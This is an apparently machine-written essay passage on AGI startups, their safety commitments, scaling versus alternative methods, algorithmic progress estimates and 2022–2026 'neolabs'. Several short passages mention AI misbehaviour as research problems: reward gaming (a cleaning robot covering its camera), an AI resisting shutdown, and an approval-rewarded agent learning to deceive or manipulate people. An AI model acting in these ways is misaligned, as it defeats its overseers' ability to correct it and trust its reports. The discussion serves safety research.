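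Rosa (2018), in *Solving the AI Race finalists*, announced six winners, who shared $15,000, or 0.3% of the challenge's $5 million fund, and were invited to a conference in Prague. The round produced proposals but no agreement between developers. Rosa said this first stage was meant to collect a wide range of ideas, and that later work would set concrete measures of success and test how robust the solutions were.

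GoodAI also had a safety team and took part in the wider discussion of AGI safety. Foresight Institute's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), a report on coordination between AGI developers and great powers, lists GoodAI's Olga Afanasjeva alongside Baum and a member of MIRI. GoodAI probably did more about safety than any other small AGI company of the period, but it is unclear how much this changed the way it built its own AI.

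DeepMind and OpenAI contributed more to the research itself. Everitt and his co-authors describe research agendas that the two companies published in 2016 and 2017, which turned vague fears about AGI into problems that researchers could study in small programs. One is reward gaming. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt might cover its camera. Another is interruptibility, which means that an AI should not resist being switched off. Others include side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase because nobody told it not to, and safe exploration, which means learning by trial and error without disastrous mistakes.

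The two companies also worked together. In one project, people compared short clips of a program's behaviour, and the program learned what to aim for from their choices. Developers later trained chatbots on people's ratings in much the same way, so this safety research became part of the dominant paradigm. Small companies with unusual designs had less to offer each other, because a safety method for Cyc's logic would not have helped Numenta.

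### Commitments after a sale or a change of product

DeepMind is the most important test of whether a safety commitment can survive a sale, and its history suggests that a buyer finds it easier to fund safety researchers than to give up the power to overrule them. DeepMind published its safety agenda three years after Google bought it and was still active on safety in the 2020 survey, but its founders had less success in keeping formal control. Google never disclosed who sat on the safety board, so outsiders could not tell whether the board had any influence. DeepMind also spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but those talks ended in 2021 without one, and Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain two years later.

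Vicarious's safety rating rose from moderate to active between the two surveys because its published principles discussed safety at length. By then the company was building robots, and what it meant by safety had changed too, as it now promised "high standards of industrial safety". Keeping a robot arm from injuring a warehouse worker is valuable, but it is a different problem from controlling a superintelligence. Alphabet, the new owner, divided the company in 2022 and had no obvious duty to follow Vicarious's principles.

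Most of the other companies that were sold had made few safety commitments. Maluuba counted as moderate on safety partly because Microsoft belonged to an industry group concerned with AI safety and one of Maluuba's researchers had welcomed the discussion while warning against fear-mongering. In 2016, Bas Steunebrink, a co-founder of NNAISENSE, had proposed a research project on the safety of AI that learns from experience. NNAISENSE now develops a model of financial markets for its owner, so it probably no longer plans to build AGI or needs to make it safe.

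Cyc changed its product without being sold, but it earned the label "active" for its ability to show its reasoning. That ability is part of how the program works, so this kind of safety does not depend on an owner keeping a promise. It is also limited, because checking a long argument takes time, and a readable argument does not stop anyone from using the program to do harm.

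## Why large-scale training overtook the other approaches

Most of the AGI projects in the 2020 survey were small, and many had their own designs. That same year, GPT-3 showed how much a language model could improve just by being made larger, and large-scale training has produced the most capable systems since. Many researchers think it overtook the other approaches because it is a better way to build AI. Others point out that it also suited the available chips and received far more computing power than the alternatives.

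### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for large-scale methods in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He wrote that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had proved "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin".

Sutton's explanation starts with the price of computing, which has fallen exponentially for decades. The available computing power hardly changes during a typical research project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. But over a slightly longer period computers become far more powerful, and a program designed around human knowledge often cannot make good use of the extra power. A simpler method that can use it eventually overtakes that program. Sutton thinks the two kinds of method that can use almost any amount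 of computation are search, which tries out possibilities, and learning.

He supports this with four cases. The program that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years building human understanding of the game into their programs. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from self-play. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

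All four are narrow tasks with a clear measure of success, and Sutton picked them after the fact. He leaves out general methods that used plenty of computing power and still failed. His argument also allows for human ideas. Somebody had to invent the transformer, and the vision networks he praises have a few built-in assumptions about images. Sutton advises looking for ideas that help a program find things out for itself.

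Among the AGI startups, Cyc fits Sutton's argument best, because its staff spent decades writing down knowledge, work that faster computers could not do for them. Sutton also warns against building in simple ideas about space and objects, which Vicarious and the Thousand Brains Project both did. OpenCog fits less well, since it was meant to learn most of what it knew and one of its main components searched for programs. LLMs are also an awkward fit, because Sutton wanted agents that "discover like we can" and pre-training fills a model with what people have already discovered. But the training method is general and keeps improving with scale. OpenAI's chief scientist takes a view close to Sutton's in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), writing that modern AI's varied techniques mostly harness one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data.

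### Better algorithms that need large scale

As computing power grew, methods also improved, so a model could reach the same ability with less training compute. This improvement is called algorithmic progress. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that training had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with efficiency doubling roughly every eight months. If everyone could use these better methods, small groups would benefit greatly.

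In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the gain came from. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a 7.9-fold gain. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Including published estimates for other changes, such as better data, raised the total to about 76-fold. That left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

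They then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and compared how fast each improved. Their measure was the loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the text that actually comes next. For each design they fitted a curve:

*loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)*

*C* is the training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest of the loss is avoidable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times more compute removed about 19% of the transformer's avoidable loss but only 14% of the LSTM's. Because this small difference compounds, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an avoidable loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale of notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain from switching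 from the LSTM to the transformer. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent algorithm, meaning its advantage changes with the amount of compute.

An even clearer example is a change in how developers divide their compute between a larger network and more text. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens (words or parts of words). In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger network. Two years later a DeepMind team found that the network and the text should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two recipes using DeepMind's formula:

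*loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28*

Their equations give the following figures. The last column shows how many times less compute the 2022 recipe needs to match the 2020 recipe.

| Training compute | 2020 recipe | 2022 recipe | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 270 million weights, 6.2 billion tokens | 230 million weights, 7.3 billion tokens | 1.0× |
| 10²² FLOP | 41 billion weights, 40 billion tokens | 5.2 billion weights, 320 billion tokens | 3.4× |
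| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.4 trillion weights, 260 billion tokens | 120 billion weights, 14 trillion tokens | 46× |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2020 and 2022 recipes are almost the same and give almost the same results. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2020 recipe produces an enormous network trained on far too little text. The shortage of text adds 0.26 to the loss, while the network's limited size adds only 0.02. The 2022 recipe balances the two at about 0.09 and 0.07, which lowers the total loss from 1.97 to 1.85. A laboratory limited to 10¹⁹ FLOP would have had no reason to prefer the 2022 recipe.

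Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3.7-fold gain from the new recipe for 2023 models and a 2.6-fold gain from all the changes that help equally at every scale. This brings the combined gain since LSTMs to about 3,360-fold. Because these gains multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer and the new recipe account for 88% of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in computer chips they expect from a decade of Moore's law. Small developers therefore gained much less from better algorithms than large ones did.

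The exact figures are very uncertain. The final experiments took three days on eight chips, and the largest transformer had 29 million weights. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes the study as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to about 35,900, even if the curves still matched the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The calculation also assumes that developers followed the 2020 recipe until 2022, which is unclear for many models.

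The general conclusion is more secure, because the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain throughout that range. It may even understate how much of the gain depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, as a constant twofold gain. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies that found the gain grew with compute, to 7-fold and 20-fold at large scale.

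### The dispute over algorithmic progress

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. Epoch AI calculates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. A MIRI analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), puts the figure at 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025. It looks at how much compute later models need to reach a level that others have already reached. Epoch AI points out that distillation can reduce this amount, so part of the gain is available only to developers who are catching up.

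Steven Byrnes thinks the usual estimates of algorithmic progress are misleading. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), he guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from a properly tuned transformer, add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. To show how estimates go wrong, he imagines that developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then invent nothing until 2025. If the transformer's advantage grows tenfold with scale over those years, a study that uses LSTMs as its baseline will report tenfold algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem in a series of ever larger models, whose efficiency grew by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but did not grow when measured against ordinary transformers.

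Byrnes also doubts an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about fourfold progress a year. He suspects that it counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and because they are hard to connect, the share of total chip capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40%. Engineers then bring that share back to 60%. They may regard this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but multiplying it by the growth in chips would overestimate progress. Byrnes's warning is reasonable, although he has never trained an LLM and had to guess what Amodei was counting.

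To check his view, Byrnes looked at how much the cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. Seven years later, the programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat did as well on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, adapting the software to the chips for 2.5, and better data for 8. These are guesses that happen to multiply to the right total, so they show only that his view is consistent with the result.

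Better data may also explain much of what people call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for this view. Early LLMs learned from largely unfiltered web pages, while later ones also learned from text carefully selected or artificially generated for the tasks developers cared about. Companies now spend billions of dollars on such data and on practice environments for reinforcement learning.

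Han and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They chose one published model recipe and one public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on many combinations, and gave them ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. These gains were mostly independent, so a developer could benefit from the newest data without using the newest recipe.

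This result is compatible with the Gundlach study. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and worked at a scale where many newer recipes have little advantage. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict a fixed collection of text, so their experiments would miss most of the benefit of better data. Patel and Han also argue that the main value of better recipes was to make very large training runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable. They expect careful data filtering to matter less for large models, which can learn from almost anything.

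Companies now pay experts to write training examples for models, which partly qualifies Sutton's argument. But a general learning method can combine these examples with vast amounts of other text, whereas Cyc's staff had to work out a precise rule for each piece of knowledge they put into the program.

None of these studies explains the latest acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The trend alone doesn't show how much of this came from compute, data or algorithms. It also leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, because this loss measures only the pre-trained model, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*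 (Kaplan, 2026). If better algorithms caused much of the acceleration, the leading companies are well placed to find more of them, since they can test ideas that work only at a large scale.

### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Sara Hooker offers a different reason why some research ideas win. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), she uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

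Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but deep networks need huge numbers of multiplications that can run at the same time, and ordinary processors did them slowly. Anyone who judged neural networks by their results in 1995 would have rejected the approach that now leads the field. Graphics chips, developed for video games and films, were much better at these calculations. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

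When the symbolic AI project Cyc began, symbolic AI had better tools than neural networks did. Until the mid-1990s most AI researchers used LISP and Prolog, programming languages well suited to logic, and several experimental computers of the 1980s also favoured logic programs.

More recent alternatives have been poorly suited to chips made for standard neural networks. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to track how the parts of an object fit together, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on these chips. Numenta's sparse networks had a similar problem. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. The low end of that cost range is three times GoodAI's entire $10 million.

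Success also attracts further support. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) explains that because transformers run efficiently on graphics chips, they attract better software, more tests and more investment, which can make their success look inevitable. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that researchers may therefore be neglecting text diffusion, which produces a passage by refining it in several rounds. It adds that concentrating on methods that suit existing chips can also speed up progress, as it did for deep learning.

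Hooker's history shows that hardware can delay a good idea for decades, but it does not show that today's alternatives are good ideas. She acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a method would have succeeded on different hardware. Her account is also compatible with Sutton's. Computing became cheaper for everyone, but some methods could use the new chips much more easily than others.

### What the startups' failures can show

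If Sutton and Hooker are both partly right, how strongly an AGI startup's failure counts against its method depends on how thoroughly the method was tested. To use invented numbers, suppose a design has a 10% chance of being a workable route to AGI. If a workable design would still fail 90% of the time with a startup's resources, and an unworkable one 99% of the time, failure lowers that chance only to about 9%. If the test was thorough enough that a workable design would fail only 30% of the time, and an unworkable one still 99% of the time, failure lowers it to about 3%.

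Cyc comes closest to a thorough test of hand-written knowledge. It had four decades and suitable software, and it mainly lacked people to write rules, a shortage that better chips would not have solved. Its failure is strong evidence against hand-written knowledge as a complete route to AGI, but much weaker evidence against combining logic with an LLM.

The brain-inspired methods and OpenCog were never tested at anything like the scale of GPT-3, so their failure is weaker evidence about what they could do with more computing power. But their supporters cannot attribute everything to scale, because Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's steeper improvement with eight chips and models of at most 29 million weights. A company with Vicarious's $250 million could have run similar tests, and a similarly steep improvement would have been a good reason to fund a larger trial. The lack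 of such a result for Numenta's HTM is evidence against the method, but it is not decisive, because some advantages, such as that of the 2022 training recipe, appear only at a larger scale.

The failures are poor evidence about methods that nobody has tried. The Gundlach study has a similar limit, since it compares neural networks that learn from the same kind of text. A very different method might improve with scale in another way or need little compute. But if a new method's advantage depends on scale, a small group could invent it, test it on a few chips and abandon it without finding out how good it was.

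## New companies betting on other methods, 2022 to 2026

Several of the newer AGI startups can afford to test a method at the scale of GPT-3, which few of the earlier ones could have done. Since 2022, and especially since 2025, well-known researchers have left the large AI companies because they think today's language models lack something important. Journalists call the resulting companies "neolabs". Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, writes that veterans of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic started many of them. Some neolabs, such as Thinking Machines Lab, stay close to the dominant paradigm, but the companies in this table say they are looking for alternatives to it.

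| Company | Led by | Main bet | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Ilya Sutskever | Undisclosed method for better generalisation | $7 billion |
| Flapping Airplanes | Asher and Ben Spector, Aidan Smith | Training with less data and computing power | $1.18 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Reinforcement learning without human data | $1.1 billion |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | Predicting in an abstract space | $1.03 billion |
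| Flourish | Thomas Reardon | Brain-inspired AI that uses less energy | About $500 million sought |
| Keen Technologies | John Carmack | Learning in real time | $20 million (2022) |

The figure for SSI comes from Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). The figures for Flapping Airplanes and Flourish come from Stanciuc's *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (2026).

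### Learning more from less

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded SSI a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. According to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), a Chinese profile of the company, SSI published no research in its first two years, and its website had little more than a mission statement and job ads. Investors still valued it at $32 billion in 2025.

Sutskever has explained his reasons mainly in interviews. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to research. He expected larger models to keep improving but not to bring another leap of the same size. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in about ten hours.

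SSI's own need for computing power is growing fast. Nvidia bought a stake in July 2026, and Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI expected ten times as much computing power within a year. The deal gives SSI access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems, according to Chen (2026) in *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's SSI*. In August a partner at one of SSI's investors said he had tried the year's most important new model, but he did not name it. According to an unverified rumour, a smaller laboratory had made a breakthrough in continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after release. These hints are very weak evidence of how SSI's method works. If its product is a language model, as Globes expected, SSI may be closer to the dominant paradigm than Sutskever's talk of a new age suggests.

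Flapping Airplanes has said more about its aims, which include training models on less data. There is certainly room for improvement. A child hears roughly 100 million words by the early teens, while Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as many. The comparison is unfair to the model in some ways, since children also see and touch things, and evolution has shaped their brains. But closing even a small part of that gap would be valuable.

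Flapping Airplanes' early work is less radical. It has been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and Asher Spector said that getting 10% more out of each chip would be very valuable. At the sixfold yearly progress Epoch AI estimates for training, a 10% gain equals about three weeks of progress. The company plans to sell its technology to other AI companies, so if it succeeds, the frontier labs may be among its first customers.

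### Predicting in an abstract space

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he thinks LLMs are a dead end. He likes to compare them with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, as much as the text used to train a large model. The child has learned how objects move and fall without reading anything.

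The calculation suggests that AI could learn a great deal from video. It is weaker evidence that vision is necessary, because neighbouring moments of video are nearly identical and people born blind grow up just as intelligent. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's model Claude in November 2026 is also hard to reconcile with "dead end". LeCun's case is stronger for robots and other work in the physical world.

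AMI Labs is building world models, which predict how a situation will develop and how an action would change it. The obvious way to train one is to have it predict the next frame of a video, but much of a frame is unpredictable. Suppose a leaf in the wind is equally likely to move left or right. A network that minimises its average pixel error will predict a faint leaf in both places, an outcome that never happens, and will waste capacity trying to predict every other leaf in the scene.

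LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network, the encoder, turns each picture into a list of numbers that summarises it. Another, the predictor, estimates the next summary from the current one and the action taken. Training reduces the distance between the two:

*error = ‖predictor(encoder(now), action) − encoder(next)‖²*

Because the encoder also produces the target, it can omit the leaves and keep the car coming down the street. But it can also turn every picture into the same list of zeros, which makes the error zero even though the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy is to compute the target with an average of the encoder's recent versions, much as Curious AI did with unlabelled pictures. Another is to penalise the encoder when its summaries vary too little.

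To choose an action, the program runs many possible sequences of actions through the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the summary of the goal. LeCun and his colleagues tested this at Meta in 2025 with a model named V-JEPA 2. They trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. In laboratories that were not in its training data, the model directed an arm to pick up an unfamiliar object and move it, and succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts. It needed pictures of the goal and of the intermediate stages. Planning took about 16 seconds per action, compared with four minutes for a model that generated video.

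These are good results for so little robot data, but moving a cup is a long way from general intelligence. Tech Times reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 gave theoretical support to JEPA's training target but also found that current models remained brittle. According to 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁*, AMI's Pascale Fung argued at a July conference that JEPA had a natural structural advantage over world models that generate pictures. Nobody has yet shown how the approach would handle a contract or a mathematical proof.

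Like LLMs, JEPA uses large neural networks and learns by prediction. It differs mainly in predicting summaries instead of text, and in planning its actions instead of learning them by reinforcement. It would branch off after 2010 on Scott Alexander's family tree, which makes it a fairly close relative of LLMs.

### Learning from experience without human data

David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to build a "superlearner" that would discover all knowledge through its own experience, with no pre-training, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by the company's investors Huang and Lin. In April 2026 the company raised the largest seed investment ever in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion.

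AlphaZero is the best evidence that this can work. Its network takes a board position, gives each legal move a probability, and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program uses these estimates to explore about 800 continuations, returning most often to the moves that look best. If the network gives a move a 10% probability but the search spends 60% of its visits on it because the positions that follow keep looking good, training pushes the 10% towards 60%. Training also pushes the estimate of the winner towards the actual result of the game. The next search then starts from better estimates and produces better training targets. After three days of this training, AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version that played only Go, won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol.

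Go has exact rules, a clear winner and a simulator that takes almost no compute to run. Most real tasks have none of these. An untrained agent also has to succeed occasionally to learn from rewards. If a task requires the right choice among ten options at each of 12 steps, random attempts will succeed about once in a trillion tries. Self-play avoids this problem because one side always wins. For other tasks, pre-training on human text is a very effective way to start much closer to success. The agents in OpenAI's Universe project had no such pre-training, and they learned too slowly.

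Earlier work by Silver's colleagues also relied on human examples. Kahn reports that three of Ineffable's new "cofounders", Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which reached the top level of the video game StarCraft II in 2019. AlphaStar began by imitating hundreds of thousands of human games. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Richard Sutton's 2025 manifesto for this approach, cites DeepMind's mathematics program AlphaProof, which generated about 100 million proofs by practice but started from about 100,000 that people had written.

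Antonelli (2025), in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience*, notes that Silver and Sutton credit LLMs with generality but argue that a program that imitates people will have trouble going beyond what people know. They want agents that learn continuously from rewards in the world, such as a user's resting heart rate for health advice or exam results for teaching. These rewards come slowly, so an agent that waits a term for exam results gets far less practice than one that plays a game of Go in minutes.

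Ineffable may find a way around this. In 2025 Oh, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind had a program discover its own rule for reinforcement learning, and that rule beat the best hand-designed ones on Atari games. However, the company still plans to use expensive hardware. It chose Google Cloud to supply Vera Rubin chips, according to *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026).

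Sutton is aiming for something much smaller. In 2023 he joined Keen Technologies, the company of John Carmack, who programmed the video game *Doom*. Carmack had said that AGI would probably take tens of thousands of lines of code, which one person could write. Keen has since built a robot that plays Atari games on a real console with a camera and a joystick, where delays and worn parts cause problems that don't arise in a simulator. In July 2026 Sutton left to start Oak Lab, which wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

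The brain runs on about the same power, roughly 20 watts. Over 20 years it uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, which an Nvidia H100 chip running at its full 700 watts would use in about seven months. If Oak Lab reached its target with a system that had anything like human ability, thousands of small groups could afford to copy it.

Its best published evidence concerns one obstacle, which is that a network can gradually lose its ability to learn. Sutton and his colleagues at the University of Alberta trained an ordinary network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart in images. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. They preserved the network's ability to learn with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few of the least useful units to new random values. Sutton now says that the ideas behind this method also make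 "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of old knowledge during new training, "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. That claim goes further than the experiment supports, because a network can stay able to learn and still forget.

### Searching for programs

François Chollet thinks general intelligence means learning new skills efficiently, and in 2019 he published a test of it called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeats his accusation that OpenAI "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing so much of the field into language models. In January 2025, Chollet and Mike Knoop announced a company of their own, Ndea.

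Ndea is betting on program synthesis. The system searches for a short program that reproduces the examples it is given, such as "find the largest shape, turn it by 90 degrees and paint it red", instead of storing the skill in billions of weights. Two or three examples can be enough to find such a program, and people can read it. MOSES, the program-learning part of OpenCog, was based on the same idea.

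Searching for programs is difficult because there are so many candidates. With 50 building blocks, there are 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, possible ten-step programs. If a neural network can narrow each step to five plausible choices, only 5¹⁰, or about ten million, remain. Ndea wants to combine the two methods, using deep learning to narrow the choices and search to provide precision.

A project by two independent researchers shows how far the search can get without a neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, present AlexNot, which improves programs by simulated evolution. It favours the program that gives the shortest total description of the examples:

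*score = length of the program + length of the corrections it needs*

A rule that fits every example needs no corrections, and neither does a program that merely lists the answers, but such a program is very long. AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public puzzles (13.33%) in ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of the test. It used 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035. When Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, the neural network that won the 2025 contest, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, a few points more than NVARC alone.

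AlexNot's cost is remarkably low, but its score is modest. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026, at over $10 per puzzle. AlexNot also has built-in pattern-matchers for the kinds of things ARC puzzles contain, and its designers could study the public puzzles. Case and Danger present it as a proof of concept for hybrids and do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. They also used a version of AlexNot to rediscover known equations from noisy measurements.

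Program search works only where a computer can check candidate programs against examples, which rules out much human work. Frontier models can also search for programs. In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each puzzle in the first version of ARC, kept those that fitted the examples, and solved about half of the puzzles in a public set. A breakthrough in program search could therefore help the frontier labs as much as Ndea.

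### How to judge a surprising small result

In the summer of 2025, a little-known Singapore startup called Sapient Intelligence seemed to have made the kind of unexpected breakthrough that worries people. Its Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) had about 27 million weights, less than a quarter as many as the first GPT model. Sapient reported a score of 40.3% on the first version of ARC, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini. The company credited the model's brain-inspired design, in which a slow module plans and a fast one works out the details.

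ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet and Knoop created to run the test, tried HRM on puzzles Sapient had never seen. Two months later, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published an even smaller successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which ARC Prize also tested.

| Model | Weights | ARC-AGI-1, developer's score | ARC-AGI-1, hidden puzzles | ARC-AGI-2, developer's score | ARC-AGI-2, hidden puzzles |
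|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 40% | 32% | 5% | 2% |
| TRM | 7 million | 45% | 40% | 8% | 6% |

The scores fell on hidden puzzles but were still remarkable for such small networks. ARC Prize then removed or replaced parts of HRM to find out what produced the scores. When it replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, performance stayed within about five percentage points of HRM's without any tuning, so the brain-inspired hierarchy contributed little.

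Much more of HRM's performance came from an outer loop that Sapient had barely discussed. The loop feeds the model's answer back in to try to improve it, up to 16 times. A single round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and using refinement during training mattered more than using it during the test.

ARC Prize also looked at the training data. HRM had trained on the example pairs from the puzzles it was tested on, though not on their answers. This is legitimate, because every solver sees those pairs. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on these pairs, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full version. Most of its ability came from fitting those particular puzzles, so it would need new training for a new set. Sapient had also made about 1,000 variants of each puzzle by rotating the grids and swapping colours, but about 300 were enough to get the same result, and even 30 came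 close.

TRM supports this analysis. Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped the hierarchy, kept the refinement and used a single two-layer network, which performed better at about a quarter of the size.

HRM showed that repeated refinement lets a tiny network do well on one kind of puzzle. The finding is real and useful, and any laboratory could adopt it, but it is not a new route to AGI. The tests that revealed this are cheap and would suit almost any similar claim. They try the model on hidden problems, compare it with an ordinary network of the same size, and remove one part at a time. ARC Prize is not entirely neutral, since its founders run a company with a competing method, but the code was public and others could repeat the work. These tests are less useful for predicting how a much larger version would perform. To learn that, a developer would need to measure models of several sizes, as Gundlach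 and colleagues did with transformers.

### What the founders say about safety

SSI is the only one of these companies named after safety. It says it will develop safety and ability together, as parts of one technical problem, and shield that work from commercial pressure. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever said he hoped to build AI that cares about all sentient life. He had also become more sympathetic to gradual release, because he thought people would not take powerful AI seriously until they saw it. SSI has published no research, so outsiders cannot tell whether it knows how to make an AI care about anything. SSI would easily have counted as "active" on safety by the loose standard of Fitzgerald's 2020 survey.

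LeCun would have counted as dismissive. In October 2026 he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Anthropic's chief executive "deluded", according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He does have a proposal for control. A JEPA-based agent chooses actions by minimising a cost, so its designers could add fixed penalties:

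*total cost = distance from the goal + penalties for breaking safety rules*

The agent would then reject any plan it predicted would break a rule, which is more direct than training a chatbot to refuse. But the penalties apply to the encoder's summaries, and an encoder that has learned to ignore leaves might also ignore something that matters, such as a hand near a machine. Someone also has to express "do no harm" as a formula.

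Silver and Sutton acknowledge in their manifesto that agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to step in. They answer that people could correct a bad reward gradually as its effects appear, and that the time needed for physical experiments would slow progress. Steven Byrnes replied that an agent rewarded for people's approval would learn to deceive or manipulate them if that earned more approval. The dispute matters more for Ineffable than for an LLM company because a system trained without human data would not start out imitating human habits and norms.

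Other founders think a sudden takeoff is unlikely. Carmack has said he does not expect one, and Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an AI improving itself would run into bottlenecks, as science does. VERSES has worked on a technical standard that would let machines read the rules that apply to them in a given place. Flapping Airplanes presents its work mainly as a way to make AI cheaper, which would leave most decisions about safety to its customers.

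### Richer than the startups of the 2000s, and closer to deep learning

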